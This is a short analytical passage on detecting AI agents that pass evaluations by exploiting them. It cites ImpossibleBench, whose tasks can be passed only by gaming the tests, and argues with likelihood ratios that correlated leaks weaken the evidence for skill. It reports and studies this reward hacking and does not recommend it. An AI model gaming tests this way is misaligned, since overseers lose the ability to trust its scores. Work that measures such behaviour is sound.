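Some tests can reveal that a channel is open without identifying which one. *ImpossibleBench* uses tasks whose instructions contradict the tests, so an agent can pass only by exploiting the evaluation. Hidden performance measures and held-out tests can similarly show that reward and results have diverged before anyone knows why.

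The objection therefore defeats the claim that an evaluation has no side channels, but some scores can still be evidence of skill. Suppose a skilled agent passes each of three different tests 90% of the time, and an unskilled agent with an unknown shortcut passes each 30% of the time. One pass has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of skill. If the shortcut's chances of working in the three tests are independent, passing all three has a ratio of 27. But if all three tests leak the same answer, an agent that finds it once will pass them all, so the second and third passes add almost no evidence.
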